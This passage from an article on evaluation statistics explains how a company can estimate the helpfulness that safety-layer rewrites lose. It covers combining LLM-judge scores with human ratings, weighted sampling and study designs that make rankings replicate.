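*Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), extended the approach to medians, regressions and other statistics. Their formula for averages gives the predictions full weight, and they note that survey researchers already knew it as the difference estimator. In six applications, from protein structure to income, the method needed 15 to 60 percent fewer human or laboratory labels to establish a finding. For the share of galaxies with spiral arms, it needed 189 labels instead of 449. Treating the predictions as true gave narrow intervals that missed the right answer.

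The method saves less in translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested it on WMT comparisons between translation systems. On four of the paper's data sets, the best metric would save 10 to 16 percent of the human ratings and BLEU would save 1 to 4 percent. A metric's agreement with human judgments of whole systems predicted these savings poorly. On English-to-German data from 2022, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy but would save 9 percent, while a version of MetricX that ranked sixth would save 15.5 percent.

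The savings are small partly because a comparison depends on the difference between two scores. Averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, the correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, depending on the data set, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences. Helpfulness cost is also a difference, between a draft and its rewrite. A judge may recognise good answers but be poor at estimating how much a rewrite lost, so the company should measure how well the judge's estimates of the loss correlate with human estimates.

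Human ratings are still necessary even if combining them with an LLM judge's scores saves little. When Gao and colleagues used only the LLM judge GEMBA, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. When they combined GEMBA's scores with human ratings, the intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

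The method needs a reasonable number of ratings because the company must estimate *λ* from them. In simulations with 20 ratings, a standard significance test found a difference where none existed in up to 12 percent of cases, instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how large a result chance can produce, kept this error rate close to 5 percent.

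*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, since the judge may be reliable for some pairs and not for others. In its simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. A company comparing several rewriters could also weight the judge separately for each pair.

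### What the average hides

Suppose the safety layer rewrites 2 percent of all answers, and the rewritten answers lose 15 points on average. The average loss over all traffic is then 0.02 × 15, or 0.3 points. Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes only the second makes a substantial loss look negligible. The second figure would also fall by about half if the number of harmless conversations doubled, even if the rewrites did not improve.

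The choice of figure also affects which answers to sample. A random sample of 400 answers from all traffic would contain only about eight rewrites, and the estimate would be 0.3 ± 0.5 points, which is too imprecise to show that there is a loss. If people rate 400 rewrites instead, the company can multiply their average loss by the known share of rewritten answers and get 0.3 ± 0.06. This assumes that no meaning is lost in answers the safety layer doesn't change.

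Even the average over rewrites can hide a few severe losses among many harmless rewrites. Suppose a rewriter leaves four answers in five unharmed and takes 75 points off the fifth, as when the tenant loses both the deadline and the exception. The average loss is 15 points, with a standard deviation of 30, and these are the figures the company should report:

| Figure | Estimate from 400 human ratings | 95% interval |
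|---|---|---|
| Average loss per rewritten answer | 15 points | 12.1 to 17.9 |
| Average loss over all answers | 0.30 points | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Share of rewrites that lose at least 50 points | 20% | 16% to 24% |

The company should define a severe loss before it sees the ratings. A 50-point limit is simple, but for medical or legal answers, it may be better to call any rewrite severe if it drops something the user needs to act safely.

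An LLM judge can also help estimate the share of rewrites with severe losses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the unweighted formula for yes-or-no labels and shows that it is unbiased for any sample size. Suppose the judge catches 60 percent of severe losses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other rewrites. Its labels alone would give a share of 16 percent instead of the true 20 percent. With 400 human ratings, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, or 1.6 with the best weight, compared with 2.0 for the human ratings alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that whether a corrected judge improves on human ratings alone depends on the judge's two error rates and on how common the outcome is.

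Estimating losses by topic or language takes more ratings than estimating the overall average. If the 400 ratings are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic gets 40, and its margin of error is about ±9 points. The judge's scores must also be corrected separately for each group. Suppose 90 percent of rewrites are in English and the rest are in Swahili, and the judge underestimates losses by 2 points in English and 12 in Swahili. The average correction of 3 points is right for the total but leaves the Swahili estimate 9 points too low, so the company would overlook the users who lose most.

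### Choosing which answers to rate

Random sampling can seem wasteful, because people spend time on rewrites that hardly differ. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested ways to pick more informative texts. They judged each method by how closely the ranking of systems on the chosen texts matched the ranking on the whole test set. These are the results for WMT 2023:

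| How to choose the texts | Ratings needed, compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| The metric ranks the systems as it does on the whole test set | 71% |
| The systems' translations differ most from one another | 77% |
| The metric's scores vary most between systems | 81% |
| The metric's scores are lowest | 85% |

The metric was MetricX-23. With BLEU or chrF, choosing by metric was no better than random choice, and sometimes worse.

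Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing the texts with the lowest scores. Annotators tend to need longer for these texts, and choosing them can make comparisons unfair. For example, if a safety team picks the drafts on which its current rewriter scored worst, a new rewriter will probably look better even if it is no better overall.

Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 WMT selected for human rating only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. This avoids paying people to rate near-identical translations and makes systems easier to tell apart, but the average scores no longer describe ordinary texts.

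A company that has people rate only the drafts where its rewriters' versions differ most would get a biased estimate of the average helpfulness lost. Suppose its current rewriter loses an average of 24 points on those drafts and 6 points on the rest, with 10,000 drafts in each group. The true average loss is 15 points, but the estimate would be about 24. No weighting can correct this, because the ratings contain no information about the second group.

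The company can still favour the first group if every draft has some known chance of selection. Say people rate 300 drafts from the first group and 100 from the second. The plain average would be 19.5, but the company can divide each rating by that draft's chance of selection, *πᵢ*:

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *Yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

The selection chances are 0.03 and 0.01, so the total is 300 × 24/0.03 + 100 × 6/0.01 = 300,000. Dividing by 20,000 gives 15 again. To include the judge, the company uses the same weights to average the gaps *Yᵢ* − *fᵢ*, then adds the judge's average over all rewrites.

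Uneven sampling can also be more precise. If losses have a standard deviation of 36 points in the first group and 12 in the second, splitting the 400 ratings equally gives a standard error of 1.34 points, and splitting them 300 to 100 gives 1.20. But very small chances of selection are risky, because a draft with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would count as 10,000 drafts, and one unusual rating could dominate the result.

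### Would a second study agree?

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) examined how often repeating an evaluation gives the same result. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings of English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations, with three professional raters for each document. They then simulated many studies with the same design by drawing different subsets of these ratings.

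Their measure is the probability that a second study puts every pair of systems in the same order as the first, counting only pairs for which the first found a significant difference. If the first study finds that rewriter A is better than B and C is better than D, and the second confirms only that A is better than B, the whole replication counts as a failure.

The biggest improvement came from having the same person rate all systems' translations of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the probability compared with assigning translations freely. A strict rater then lowers every system's score, so the comparison stays fair. A safety team should likewise give all versions of a draft to the same annotator.

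Riley and colleagues also found that one rating each for many documents gives more stable rankings than two ratings each for half as many. The variance formula shows why. With a budget of *B* ratings and *k* ratings per answer, the variance of a human average is

(*k σ_f̄*² + *σₐ*²) / *B*

which is smallest when *k* is 1. If the two variances are equal and the total standard deviation is 30, rating 400 answers once gives a standard error of 1.5, while rating 200 answers twice gives 1.84. A team still needs second ratings for some answers to find out how much its annotators disagree.

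The advice on dividing the work among raters is less certain. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all raters an equal share, but in the English-to-Chinese data, very unequal shares gave more stable rankings. Standardising each rater's scores helped most when the study was otherwise poorly designed.

These results concern rankings, and we can learn little about the size of the loss from a stable ranking. Suppose four people each rate 100 rewrites, and their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. This variation raises the standard error of the average from 1.5 to about 2.9, an increase far larger than the reduction a good judge could provide. Spreading the 400 ratings over 20 people would lower the standard error to about 1.9. *STABLEVAL* (2026) measures a related problem by redrawing the set of annotators and checking whether the ranking changes.
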